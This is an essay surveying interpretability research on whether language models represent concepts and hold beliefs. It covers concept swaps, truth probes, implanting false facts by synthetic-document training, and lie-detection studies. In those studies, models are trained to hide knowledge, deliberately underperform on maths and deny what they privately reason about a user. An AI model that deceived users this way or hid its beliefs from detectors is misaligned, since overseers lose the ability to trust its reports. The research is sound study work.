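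The Othello model might represent the board, or it might represent only complicated facts about the preceding list of moves. In the first study, some of the altered boards could not arise from any list of legal moves, yet the model's predictions still fitted them. This favours the view that the model represents the board, although not decisively. One could still describe the model's state for each square as a record of which player's move last claimed it, and an impossible board as a combination of these records that no legal game produces.

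Much of the research on language models since then has assumed that variables are linear. Geiger and colleagues list such work on arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall and grammar.

### Steps that a language model leaves out of its answer

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku reached particular answers. They built a substitute for parts of the model, with active components that are fewer and easier to interpret, and mapped how these influence one another for a single prompt. *J-Space* (2026), a community article about Anthropic's later research, says the tracing revealed hidden steps of reasoning, planning in poetry, and circuits shared between languages. One prompt asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and the map contained components for Texas between those for Dallas and Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas components with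 ones for California, the original model answered "Sacramento". They reported that the method gave a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tested many more hidden steps, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For every word in the model's vocabulary, they calculated how a small change in a layer's activations would affect the model's chance of producing that word, immediately or later in the text. Averaging the results over a thousand texts gave each word a direction in the space of activations. When the activations point strongly in the direction for "spider", the model is disposed to produce that word if an occasion arises.

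One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", which the model completes with "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the "spider" direction is active in the middle layers. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the activations' components along the "spider" and "ant" directions and changed nothing else, the model answered "6".

They repeated this with 50 prompts that required an unstated intermediate fact, replacing each fact with a randomly chosen alternative of the same type. The answer that fitted the alternative became the model's top answer in 70% of trials on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

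Swapping the animals took effect about 17% of the network's depth earlier than swapping "8" for "6" directly, which suggests that the model first identifies the animal and then computes the number of legs. If the animal swap had worked only by pushing the model towards outputting "6", because the direction for "ant" contains a little of the direction for "6", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

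In another control, Gurnee and colleagues tested whether these word directions matter more than the rest of a concept's representation. They averaged activations over prompts that hinted at the same intermediate fact in different ways, then split this average into a part that a few word directions could reproduce and a remainder. The first part accounted for roughly 10 to 15% of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the much larger remainder. When they swapped the remainder but held the word directions at their original values, so that later layers couldn't restore the new concept there, the answer changed in 6% of trials.

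### Whether the parts are exchangeable

If a network has symbols in Fodor and Pylyshyn's sense, the same method of replacing one symbol with another should work in every context where the first symbol occurs. Gurnee and colleagues wrote prompts about France's capital, language and continent, and replaced "France" with "China" in exactly the same way each time. The model answered with China's capital, language and continent.

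Of 192 such swaps across countries, months, animals and number words, 76 put the expected answer first. That number rose to 101 when Gurnee and colleagues doubled the strength of the swap. The swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. They failed most often when the original word's direction had been only weakly active, so the model may store some of these concepts in another form.

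These results fall between the two predictions from the 1980s. Replacing one symbol with another in an ordinary program would work every time. But if the network had only a loose collection of associations, no one would expect the same change to its activations to give the right capital, language and continent. The failures may also be partly due to the method, which is limited to concepts that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary.

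Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the model settles on one concept or keeps a mixture. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they filled the gap with a blend of the input codes for two countries. In the early layers, the activations varied smoothly with the proportions of the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the network, they were usually close to what one of the two countries would have produced alone, and they switched abruptly from one to the other as the proportions changed. Piccinini objects that brains show no sign of the circuits that let a digital machine ignore intermediate states. Training, rather than design, produced something like that effect in this network, at least for pairs of countries.

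Schweizer would say that the content still does nothing, and he makes the same objection to philosophers who treat clusters of activations as vehicles of content. The swaps don't contradict him, because researchers can only replace one set of numbers with another. But someone who had only the numbers would have had no reason to expect the same swap to change Paris to Beijing in one sentence and Europe to Asia in another. Gurnee and colleagues could predict both changes because they took the original pattern to be about France and its replacement to be about China.

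### Information that a task does not use

In another experiment, the model read a Spanish passage that never named its language. Gurnee and colleagues gave it four kinds of task and, in each, swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language.

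The swap had almost no effect on the other two tasks, which were to continue the passage and to say whether it changed language partway through. The model still continued in fluent Spanish and detected an inserted French sentence. The results were similar for eight passages.

The word "Spanish" was about equally easy to read off the activations in all four tasks, so a probe would have found the same information each time. But the model relied on that particular state in only two of the tasks, and it must have used some other record of the language to continue the passage. This strongly supports distinguishing information from use, as Harding does, and tying use to a task.

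A model can also use information that this method doesn't detect. To break lines at the right width, for example, it has to track how many characters a line contains. While the model was continuing a text, no numbers appeared among the active word directions, and replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When Gurnee and colleagues asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and the same replacement changed the answer from 46 to 65. Someone who looked only at the word directions while the model was continuing a text might have concluded that it wasn't counting.

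Removing the ten most active word directions at each position had similarly uneven effects. After the most extensive removal, the model could answer hardly any questions that depended on an unstated intermediate fact, but it did about as well as usual at judging sentiment and answering multiple-choice questions. It solved arithmetic problems much better if it could write out its steps, perhaps because it then didn't need to hold them internally.

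### Interventions that work for the wrong reason

Gurnee and colleagues invited comments from outside experts who had read their paper before its release. Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of language models, contributed to *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). He and two collaborators repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with public weights.

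Nanda and his colleagues reproduced the experiments with several languages. They failed to reproduce the ones with poetry and arithmetic, which Nanda thinks could be due to their own mistakes or to a weaker model. For questions with an unstated intermediate fact, swapping the fact had some effect, but swapping the answer always worked better. He suspects their questions were too easy. Perhaps the direction for "Paris" is roughly the direction for "France" plus one for "capital city". A model could then find the capital of the country that makes champagne by adding a general Frenchness to the idea of a capital, without first identifying the country. Swapping "France" would still change the answer, even though the model hadn't used "France" as a step in its reasoning.

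Nanda still finds the overall evidence for a store of intermediate results convincing. He gives particular weight to cases in Claude where such a shortcut is hard to imagine. In one, changing a planned rhyme from "fight" to "light" made the model write "morning" instead of "coming" before the rhyming word.

In 2023 Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Nanda described a more technical way that a swap can mislead. Suppose a network answers "yes" when e + 3d is positive, where e and d are the values of two units. Unit e is 1 for one kind of input and −1 for the other. Unit d is 0 for both. A third unit, c, is also 1 for the first kind and −1 for the second, but it has no effect on the answer.

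| | c | d | e | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First kind of input | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Second kind of input | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | no |
| First kind, after swapping along c + d | 0 | −1 | 1 | −2 | no |

The last row shows what happens if someone swaps only the sum of c and d and leaves their difference alone. The first kind of input has a sum of 1 and a difference of 1, and the second kind has a sum of −1. Replacing the first sum with the second makes c 0 and d −1. The answer changes as predicted, so the researcher may conclude that the network stores the variable in c + d. But the network normally ignores c, and d is normally always 0. The swap has turned a difference in c between the two kinds of input into activity in d, which then overrides the real variable, e.

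Swapping both c and d completely would expose this case. That swap has no effect, because it makes c equal −1 and leaves d at 0. If the network used the pair to store the variable, swapping both units should work at least as well as swapping their sum. Geiger, Wu and others replied that sound explanations can also count as illusions on Makelov and colleagues' definition. Their reply affects how often one should worry about such results, but a successful swap still needs further checks. Gurnee and colleagues ran one such check when they held the word directions fixed to show which route an effect took.

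### Codes that a rotation would miss

Rotations also miss some variables altogether. The small networks that Geiger and colleagues cite as non-linear exceptions store each symbol in a sequence as a direction and its position as a magnitude. In a simplified version with two symbols, A and B, the first symbol in the sequence adds 1 along its own direction and the second adds 0.1 along its own.

| Sequence | Amount along A | Amount along B |
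|---|---|---|
| AA | 1.1 | 0 |
| AB | 1 | 0.1 |
| BA | 0.1 | 1 |
| BB | 0 | 1.1 |

No weighted sum can show whether the second symbol is A, because it would have to score both AA and BA above AB. The first requires giving A more weight than B, and the second requires the opposite. But one can still find the second symbol easily by identifying the larger amount, subtracting 1 from it, and seeing which symbol is left. Róbert Csordás and colleagues, who discovered these codes in 2024, called them "onion" representations because one reads them layer by layer.

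Every rotation also fails here, because each rotated coordinate is a weighted sum of the originals. Someone who allowed only linear maps would wrongly conclude that the network had no separate record of the second symbol. Geiger and colleagues knew of no such code in a large pretrained language model, but they mention evidence that some variables in these models need several dimensions rather than a single direction.

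### Predicting answers to new questions

A swap that works on familiar examples may fail on others. In 2025 Jing Huang and colleagues tested whether variables they had located inside language models could predict if the models would answer correctly on unfamiliar kinds of input, such as prices in a different currency. In one method, they made swaps and checked whether the variable still had its usual effect on the new input. In the other, they read the variable's value and checked whether it led to the right answer.

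They compared these predictions with others based on the model's confidence in its answer, and on probes that ignored whether the activations had any effect. Several methods did well on familiar inputs, but those that used the causal variables did better on unfamiliar ones. Landau and Keren's warning about accidental correlations suggests why. A state that produces the answers is more likely to remain relevant on new examples than a pattern that merely correlates with correct answers in one set, since that correlation may not hold in the next.

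Different networks may also share a procedure. Sun and Toneva tried their comparison method on two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, using indirect object identification, the task of naming the recipient in a sentence. They made ten variants of each model by changing components that don't matter for the task. Two models score 1 if the first model's activations resemble the second's as closely as they resemble those of the first model's own variants.

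Similarity between models of different sizes averaged 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, while pairs from different families averaged 0.13. This agrees with earlier studies, which found different circuits in the two families. There were a few exceptions, including an unexplained similarity between one small Pythia model and a medium-sized GPT-2.

They also compared how GPT-2 predicts the next word with how it identifies parts of speech. The control was the average score over all the words and punctuation marks it had to predict, which was 0.48. Predictions of closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation scored clearly higher, as one might expect of tasks that depend mostly on grammar. Predictions of articles and prepositions scored no differently from the average.

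We can't tell what two networks' states are about just from knowing that the networks use the same procedure. Landau and Keren make this point against the "Platonic Representation Hypothesis", the claim that large models' activations grow more similar because the models are all approaching a description of the same reality. Similar activations could also come from similar training text. They add that when Gröger and colleagues corrected for accidental similarity, much of the reported convergence disappeared.

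### States that are wrong

Harding's remaining criterion, that a state must be able to misrepresent, gets the least attention in these experiments. In most of them, the researchers induce errors deliberately. After Gurnee and colleagues exchanged "Spanish" for "French", the model had a state that was wrong about the passage, and its answers were wrong in the way one would expect from that state. This is better evidence of misrepresentation than a wrong answer alone, which could have come from a fault anywhere in the network. But because the researchers introduced the error, the result shows only that the state can be wrong, not that it ever is in ordinary use.

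Huang and colleagues study mistakes that models make on their own. If a price is too high but the variable for whether it is within a range has the value "yes", and the model then answers "yes", the variable's value helps explain the mistake. The answer is still a mistake because of the question that a person asked. Someone could insist that the variable really represents a longer condition that this price satisfies.

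That reply is harder to make about the Spanish passage. The model that answered "French" also continued the text in Spanish and picked out a French sentence as foreign to the passage. So the evidence against the altered state came partly from the model's other states, not only from people who could read the passage. A system that compared these states and corrected the odd one out would have its own standard of error, of the kind Geiger and colleagues describe. In this experiment the model didn't make that correction, and gave both answers as if they were compatible.

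## Whether language models have beliefs, and which level has them

The model that called a Spanish passage French and kept writing in Spanish clearly had states that carried information about the language, but it is hard to say what it believed.

A belief is more than a state with content, because someone can also represent that it is raining by hoping for it or supposing it for the sake of argument. Chalmers (2025) argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that researchers need to tell such attitudes apart in AI systems too. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active in a model, it might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even a complete sentence might express a goal, a supposition or a description of how things are.

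To believe something is to hold it true, so a false belief is defective in a way that a false supposition is not, as *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out. Beliefs also combine, so someone who believes that it is raining and that rain makes the path slippery will usually conclude that the path is slippery. And beliefs guide action, so she will probably go another way.

### Sixteen propositions in one set of weights

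In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued that some neural networks have no beliefs in the ordinary sense. We ordinarily think of each belief as a separate state that has its own content and can cause other beliefs and behaviour. For example, Henry can forget that the car keys are in the refrigerator without forgetting anything else. Inspector Clouseau knows that the village hotel is closed and that the morning train no longer runs. When the butler claims to have stayed at the hotel and come back on that train, either belief could lead Clouseau to conclude that he is lying, and we assume there is a fact about which one did.

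Ramsey and colleagues trained a network to judge whether sixteen sentences, such as "dogs have fur", were true or false. They then trained a second network on the same sentences plus "fish have eggs". The weights of the two networks differed throughout, and no single part of the second network stored the fact about fish.

A single unit that adds two weighted inputs is enough to show how this happens. A total of 1 means "true" and 0 means "false". Suppose the inputs 2 and 1 stand for "dogs have fur", and 1 and 2 for "fish have eggs".

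| | First weight | Second weight | Dogs have fur | Fish have eggs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning about fish | 2/3 | −1/3 | 1 | 0 |
| After learning about fish | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| Change | −1/3 | +2/3 | 0 | +1 |

Both weights change, so neither is where the unit stores the fact about fish. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that if human memory works like this, people have no beliefs of the ordinary kind. They didn't claim that it does, and they expected critics such as Fodor to use the same argument against the idea that the mind is such a network.

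In the last row of the table, the two changes together alter the answer about fish but not the answer about dogs. One could reply that the unit therefore does store the fact about fish separately, but in a combination of weights, much as a rotation of a network's activations can find a variable that no single unit holds. This reply is limited, because two weights can store only two facts this way, and in a larger network there may be no change that alters one answer and leaves all the others exactly as they were.

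Other critics look for the separate states in the activations, which form a different pattern for each sentence the network considers. Ramsey and colleagues answered that activations last only a moment, whereas Henry knew where his keys were even while he was asleep. A critic can reply that a lasting belief is a disposition to produce the right pattern when the question comes up. Ramsey and colleagues objected that all the dispositions depend on the same weights, so it makes no sense to ask which one was at work in Clouseau's inference.

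Chalmers distinguishes lasting, dispositional beliefs, which a network would store in its weights, from active judgements, which would be in its activations. This distinction helps with the Clouseau case, because two judgements can be separately active even if the network doesn't store them separately. Researchers could give a language model Clouseau's evidence, replace the state for "the hotel is closed", and see whether the model still concluded that the butler was lying. They would also need to control the state for the train, since the model might otherwise use it to reach the same conclusion.

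Some philosophers think much less depends on this. In *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, Egan compares beliefs with tables and chairs, which don't cease to exist because quantum physics has no place for them. Bogdan (2015) holds that everyday talk about beliefs is a practice people developed for sharing information about one another, not a theory of the mind's inner design. If he is right, no discovery about weights could show that a model lacks beliefs. But when we say that Henry forgot one thing and nothing else, we seem to be making a claim about what changed in Henry.

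### The search for a mark of truth

If a language model holds some sentences true, its activations might differ for those sentences. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to pick out true sentences, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya". The probes did well when each was tested on a subject left out of its training data.

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt these probes for the model LLaMA 30b. A probe on the last layer classified 83% of scientific statements correctly, but only 41% of negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", which is worse than guessing. New probes trained on the positive versions of the test statements and 550 negated statements about companies scored 53%.

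A probe that ignored the word "not" would have scored about 17% on the negated statements, because it would have been right only on those whose unnegated versions it had got wrong. So the probes were responding to negation in some way, but they weren't tracking truth.

Collin Burns and colleagues had tried to avoid labelled examples by searching for a direction in the activations that assigns opposite values to a statement and its negation, as truth does. Levinstein and Herrmann found this method fragile as well. They also thought both methods faced a deeper problem, because researchers can train and test probes only on well-settled facts. For those facts, "true" coincides with "true and easy to check online" and "believed by most Westerners", so a probe could be detecting any of these properties. Requiring opposite values doesn't help much, because most Westerners' beliefs are also largely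 consistent.

### Four requirements

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, by the same two philosophers, proposes four requirements for a state to count as something like a belief. Each can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

- **Accuracy:** the state is mostly right about things that the model should know from its training.
- **Coherence:** it gives matching verdicts on "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup", and opposite verdicts on a sentence and its negation. It also covers sentences that combine others with words like "and".
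- **Uniformity:** the model marks truth in the same way whether the subject is cities, numbers or plants.
- **Use:** the model relies on the state to decide what to write.

They illustrate use with the question of whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple on a rainy walk. Suppose researchers shift the model's state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false". If the model then recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that state. The test also checks whether the model combines this belief with others, since the answer also depends on the rain and the walker's wish to stay dry.

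Uniformity is the hardest requirement to justify. It is there partly because researchers want to read a model's beliefs on subjects where they don't already know the answers. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* allows that a model might track truth piecemeal and still, in some sense, have beliefs. When it appeared in 2024, there was some evidence against uniformity, because Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark had found that the direction for truth could differ between positive and negative statements about cities. Later results are more favourable. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained probes on a model with 70 billion weights, using 200 true and false answers to general-knowledge questions, and report that the probes also worked well on other collections of simple statements.

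### Facts that researchers implant

Slocum and colleagues mainly wanted to know how deeply a model can come to believe something false. They tried to make Llama 3.3 70B believe 24 false facts, one at a time, and compared three methods. The first was persuasive prompting. The second was AlphaEdit, a method for finding a change to the weights that alters one fact and leaves others alone, as in the example with the two weights. The third was further training on 40,000 documents, written by another model, that presupposed the false fact, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

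One false fact was that people usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. Besides asking the model about cakes, the researchers had it write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last and therefore on how hot they run.

Models that had read the documents used the false facts in tasks like these, except for some of the most absurd facts. They mostly stuck to the false facts even when told that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. They also stuck to them through four rounds of debate with a second model that pointed out contradictions. In a separate test with six facts, letting a reasoning model think for longer made no consistent difference.

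Prompted models used the false facts in the same tasks but often gave them up when challenged. AlphaEdit did badly throughout. It often implanted one consequence of a fact without the others, so changing a model's answer to one sentence can fall well short of giving it a new belief.

An ordinary truth probe didn't distinguish prompting from training. It classified all but the most absurd false facts as true in both cases. So the researchers built a harder test on a smaller model, in which they implanted twenty false facts and twenty true ones. They searched for any direction in the activations that separated the false facts from the true ones and also worked on a subject left out of the probe's training.

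| Kind of false fact | Example | Implanted by documents and not detected |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | All |
| Believable earlier event | Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | 3 of 5 |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | None |
| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | None |

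The model doesn't necessarily disbelieve a fact that the probe detects. The probe may have responded to words expressing surprise, which were more common in the synthetic documents than they are in ordinary web pages.

Implanting facts in this way requires a new round of training for each set of facts. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model to believe any fact placed between two markers in its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts, each preceded by the fact it was about, and then tested it on facts it had never seen.

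They counted an answer as a success only if the model acted on the fact and never mentioned the prompt as its source. The second condition matters because the original model often went along with a false fact but nearly always said where it came from, as someone might when accepting it only for the sake of argument. Its success rate on simple questions was 9%. The rate rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. The beliefs, if that is what they were, gave way under challenge more easily than those that Slocum and colleagues' method produces.

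Since a model could learn to answer as if a claim were true without believing it, Sutradhar and Roger also examined the model's internal activity. They used the word directions that Gurnee and colleagues had developed to count how often words such as "false" and "wrong" became active in the middle layers. A false fact in the prompt made these words much more active in the original model, but in the trained model it had no more effect than a true fact. This is better evidence of belief than the answers alone, though a model that had merely stopped checking the facts in its prompt might give the same result.

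### Models that say what they don't believe

If a model has beliefs, it should be able to lie, and a good measure of its beliefs should detect the lie. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested this with two kinds of lie. They told 31 models to lie about facts the models otherwise got right, and they trained 13 models to hide something, such as deliberately doing badly at maths questions in English.

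The detectors included two probes and a classifier that used the probabilities of the model's answers to follow-up questions. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5, these scored between 0.81 and 0.85 when the same base models were told to lie, but between 0.50 and 0.65 on the models trained to hide something. Perhaps the detectors had been responding largely to instructions to lie, or to their effects, rather than to a conflict between what the model said and what it believed.

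Another possible explanation is that the trained models weren't lying. A model trained to say that the sky is green might have come to believe it, or might have learned the answer as a reflex. Cooney and colleagues found little evidence that earlier models of this kind held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. The researchers therefore trained models to write out their reasoning before answering, and used only cases where the hidden belief appeared in that reasoning. Another model that read the reasoning scored 0.82 at detecting the lies, partly because the researchers had selected cases where the belief was visible.

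They acknowledge a circularity. Researchers need a way to detect lies before they can show that a model believes the opposite of what it says, so they can never test a detector on beliefs that nobody can verify. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* considers which features would make an inner state a belief and argues, as its title indicates, that looking inside a model isn't enough to settle this. Behaviour at least gives researchers a place to start, because a supposed belief is less likely to be a reflex if it also affects tasks that the training never covered.

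### Weights, instances and characters

"The model" can mean the weights, an instance or a character, and these needn't have the same beliefs. The weights are the stored result of training. An instance is one running conversation. A character is the persona whose words the instance produces, usually a helpful assistant.

Slocum and colleagues changed the weights, so the false claim about cakes was present in every conversation. In Sutradhar and Roger's model, the weights stay the same and the prompt supplies the claim. The model can treat New York as the capital of Canada in one conversation while treating Ottawa as the capital in another, using the same weights at the same time. The weights only dispose the model to accept what the prompt contains. Similarly, two people can play the same game program at once with scores of 25 and 60, and asking for the program's score makes no sense without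 specifying which game.

A single instance can also produce characters that disagree. In a dialogue between an astronomer and a man who thinks the Earth is flat, the same activations and weights produce both sides. It makes no sense to attribute both opinions to the weights or to the instance.

Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds argued in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023) that a chatbot is always playing a part. In one of their examples, a chatbot says it has thought of an object, and the user tries to guess it by asking yes-or-no questions. If the user gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits its answers. But if the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits equally well, because it never settled on one at the start. On their account, an instance is compatible with many characters at once, and the conversation gradually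 rules some of them out. They warn against looking for a true self behind the parts.

Shanahan also argued in 2022 that a bare language model doesn't really know anything because all it does is predict sequences. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means of reaching it. Evolution favoured leaving descendants, and people track the truth about many things because doing so helped them survive and reproduce. The reply seems right, but it leaves open whether the weights, the instance or the character tracks the truth.

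In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), Chalmers asks what a user is talking to. The weights are a poor candidate because millions of people use them at the same time. So is the hardware, because one machine may handle many conversations at once and different machines may handle successive messages in the same conversation. He favours something closer to the conversation itself, a virtual instance that persists from one message to the next even if the machines running it change. He says a system has "quasi-beliefs" if its behaviour can be interpreted as though it had beliefs, whether or not it has a mind. He doubts that a trained assistant is only playing a character, since with thorough enough training the system may really have the character's quasi-beliefs.

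In *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025), Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman address the question through interpretationism, the best-interpretation approach of Davidson and Lewis. Such an account gives little support to the view that the weights have beliefs, because no sensible set of beliefs fits everything that one set of weights can produce. It gives more support to the view that the usual assistant has beliefs, because the assistant's answers mostly fit together and serve recognisable aims. However, a character in a short story might also be easy to interpret, and interpretationists need some reason not to count it as a believer. One reason might be that an assistant can act, for example by running code or sending messages, whereas a character acts only within the story.

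A character might have a belief that the weights don't have, much as SWEET16's registers can hold numbers too big for the accumulator of the 6502 that runs it. But exact rules specify what each SWEET16 register will do next, and nobody has written such rules for a character. If the instance's other states keep affecting what the character says, the character also isn't a self-contained level in the way that SWEET16 is.

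There is some evidence that language models have beliefs. Sutradhar and Roger had the original Qwen model process text that asserted a false fact from its prompt, and words such as "false" became more active inside the model as it did so. A model can therefore internally mark a sentence as false even when the sentence is written in the voice of a sincere believer. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the trained model had written the text, so the original model might have been reacting as a reader rather than playing a character.

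### A model that takes its user for a woman

One of the models that Cooney and colleagues trained separates the three candidates. They first prompted the model to treat its user as a woman and to deny it if anyone asked. They collected the model's responses, had another model tidy them, removed the prompt, and trained the model on the result. The weights now contained something that the prompt had supplied to each instance.

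When a user asked this model to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it reasoned that the user was female and wrote "je suis allée", with the feminine ending. When a user asked whether it believed the user was male or female, it wrote in its reasoning that it knew she was female and should deny it. It then answered that it had no information about the user's gender.

Suppose that Maria and Peter each ask for the translation, in separate conversations, and that neither has said anything about themselves.

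| Candidate | What it would believe | Whether that is true |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Any user is a woman | No |
| Instance talking to Maria | Maria is a woman | Yes |
| Instance talking to Peter | Peter is a woman | No |
| Character, judging by its direct answers | Nothing about the user's gender | – |

The weights can't have a belief about Maria, because nothing in them is connected to her in particular. They have a general tendency to produce beliefs about whoever is using the model. The instance is connected to her because it is processing her messages. This is the same externalist point as the one about water, with one set of weights in two conversations instead of two women on two planets. If Peter now says that he is a man, the instance in his conversation could revise its belief about him while the weights and the next conversation stay the same.

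The instance also best fits the marks of belief. It takes the user to be a woman, combines this with a rule of French grammar, and so writes "allée". Cooney and colleagues found that the assumption carried over to tasks outside the training much better than it had in earlier models of the same kind.

What the character believes depends on what counts as part of it. If the character is only the assistant in the visible answers, it claims to know nothing about the user's gender, although its French translation suggests otherwise. If the character includes the reasoning, it knows the user's gender and is lying. An interpreter who saw only the direct answers would get the belief wrong, but one who also read the translation might get it right.

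The weights are a better candidate for having standing knowledge, such as the capital of France, because the same answer is available in almost every conversation, whoever is asking. So a language model's beliefs may not all belong to one level. In Chalmers's terms, the weights would have the dispositional beliefs, and an instance would have the active judgements along with anything it had learned from the conversation.

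### Inconsistent answers

Sceptics can point out that people don't usually change their beliefs when someone rephrases a question. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother, 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity only 33% of the time when given the parent's name. Whatever GPT-4 stored about Cruise and his mother wasn't much like a single belief that he is her son.

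Newer experiments have found other inconsistencies. One of Slocum and colleagues' models used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Sutradhar and Roger's model was less likely to act on a false fact when a question presupposed the true one.

*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) treats consistency as the test of whether a model has a belief. It measured how often models' answers to multiple-choice questions were accurate and agreed with one another. Larger models tended to do somewhat better, but size wasn't the whole explanation, since the best Claude model was an early one, Claude 1.2. All these models are now old, and the questions gave them little opportunity to explain their answers.

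People are inconsistent too. Their choices can depend on how a question describes the options, and many could name a film star's mother more easily than they could recognise her name. Levinstein and Herrmann note that some economists think people whose choices change with the wording are reasonably treating it as a clue. A language model might do the same, since a request to find the errors in a text suggests that there are some. This could explain why the model rejected its own law of gravity.

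The excuse works less well for GPT-4 and Tom Cruise, because neither question contains a misleading clue. It seems better to say that the model had only part of what a person with the same belief has, because it could use the fact in one direction but often couldn't in the other. If belief comes in degrees, as *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* proposes, such results lower the degree without reducing it to zero. But a sceptic can fairly ask how low the degree has to be before "belief" becomes the wrong word.

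### Borrowed content

Another doubt is that language models only repeat what people have written, so any content their states have belongs to the human authors. Goldstein and Levinstein argue against three versions of this doubt: that a system without senses or a body can't understand words about the outside world, that a system trained to predict words is only a "stochastic parrot", and that memorised text and shallow shortcuts explain everything a language model does.

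People also borrow content from one another. Most people who believe that Neptune has moons have never seen one, and their word "Neptune" refers to the planet because they learned it from others who had learned it from astronomers. If externalists are right, a language model's words could acquire their reference in a similar way. A sceptic can answer that people borrow some words by relying on others, such as "light" and "round", that they have connected to the world themselves, while a model trained only on text has to borrow every word. This objection is weaker against models that are also trained on images.

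Borrowing the meaning of words is also different from borrowing a belief. A model gets its concepts of cakes, ovens and degrees Fahrenheit from people who wrote about them. But hardly anyone thinks that 450°F is the usual temperature for baking a cake. A language model made up the documents that said so, on instructions from researchers who knew it was false. If the trained model believes it, it did not get that belief from the researchers or from the people who wrote its original training text.
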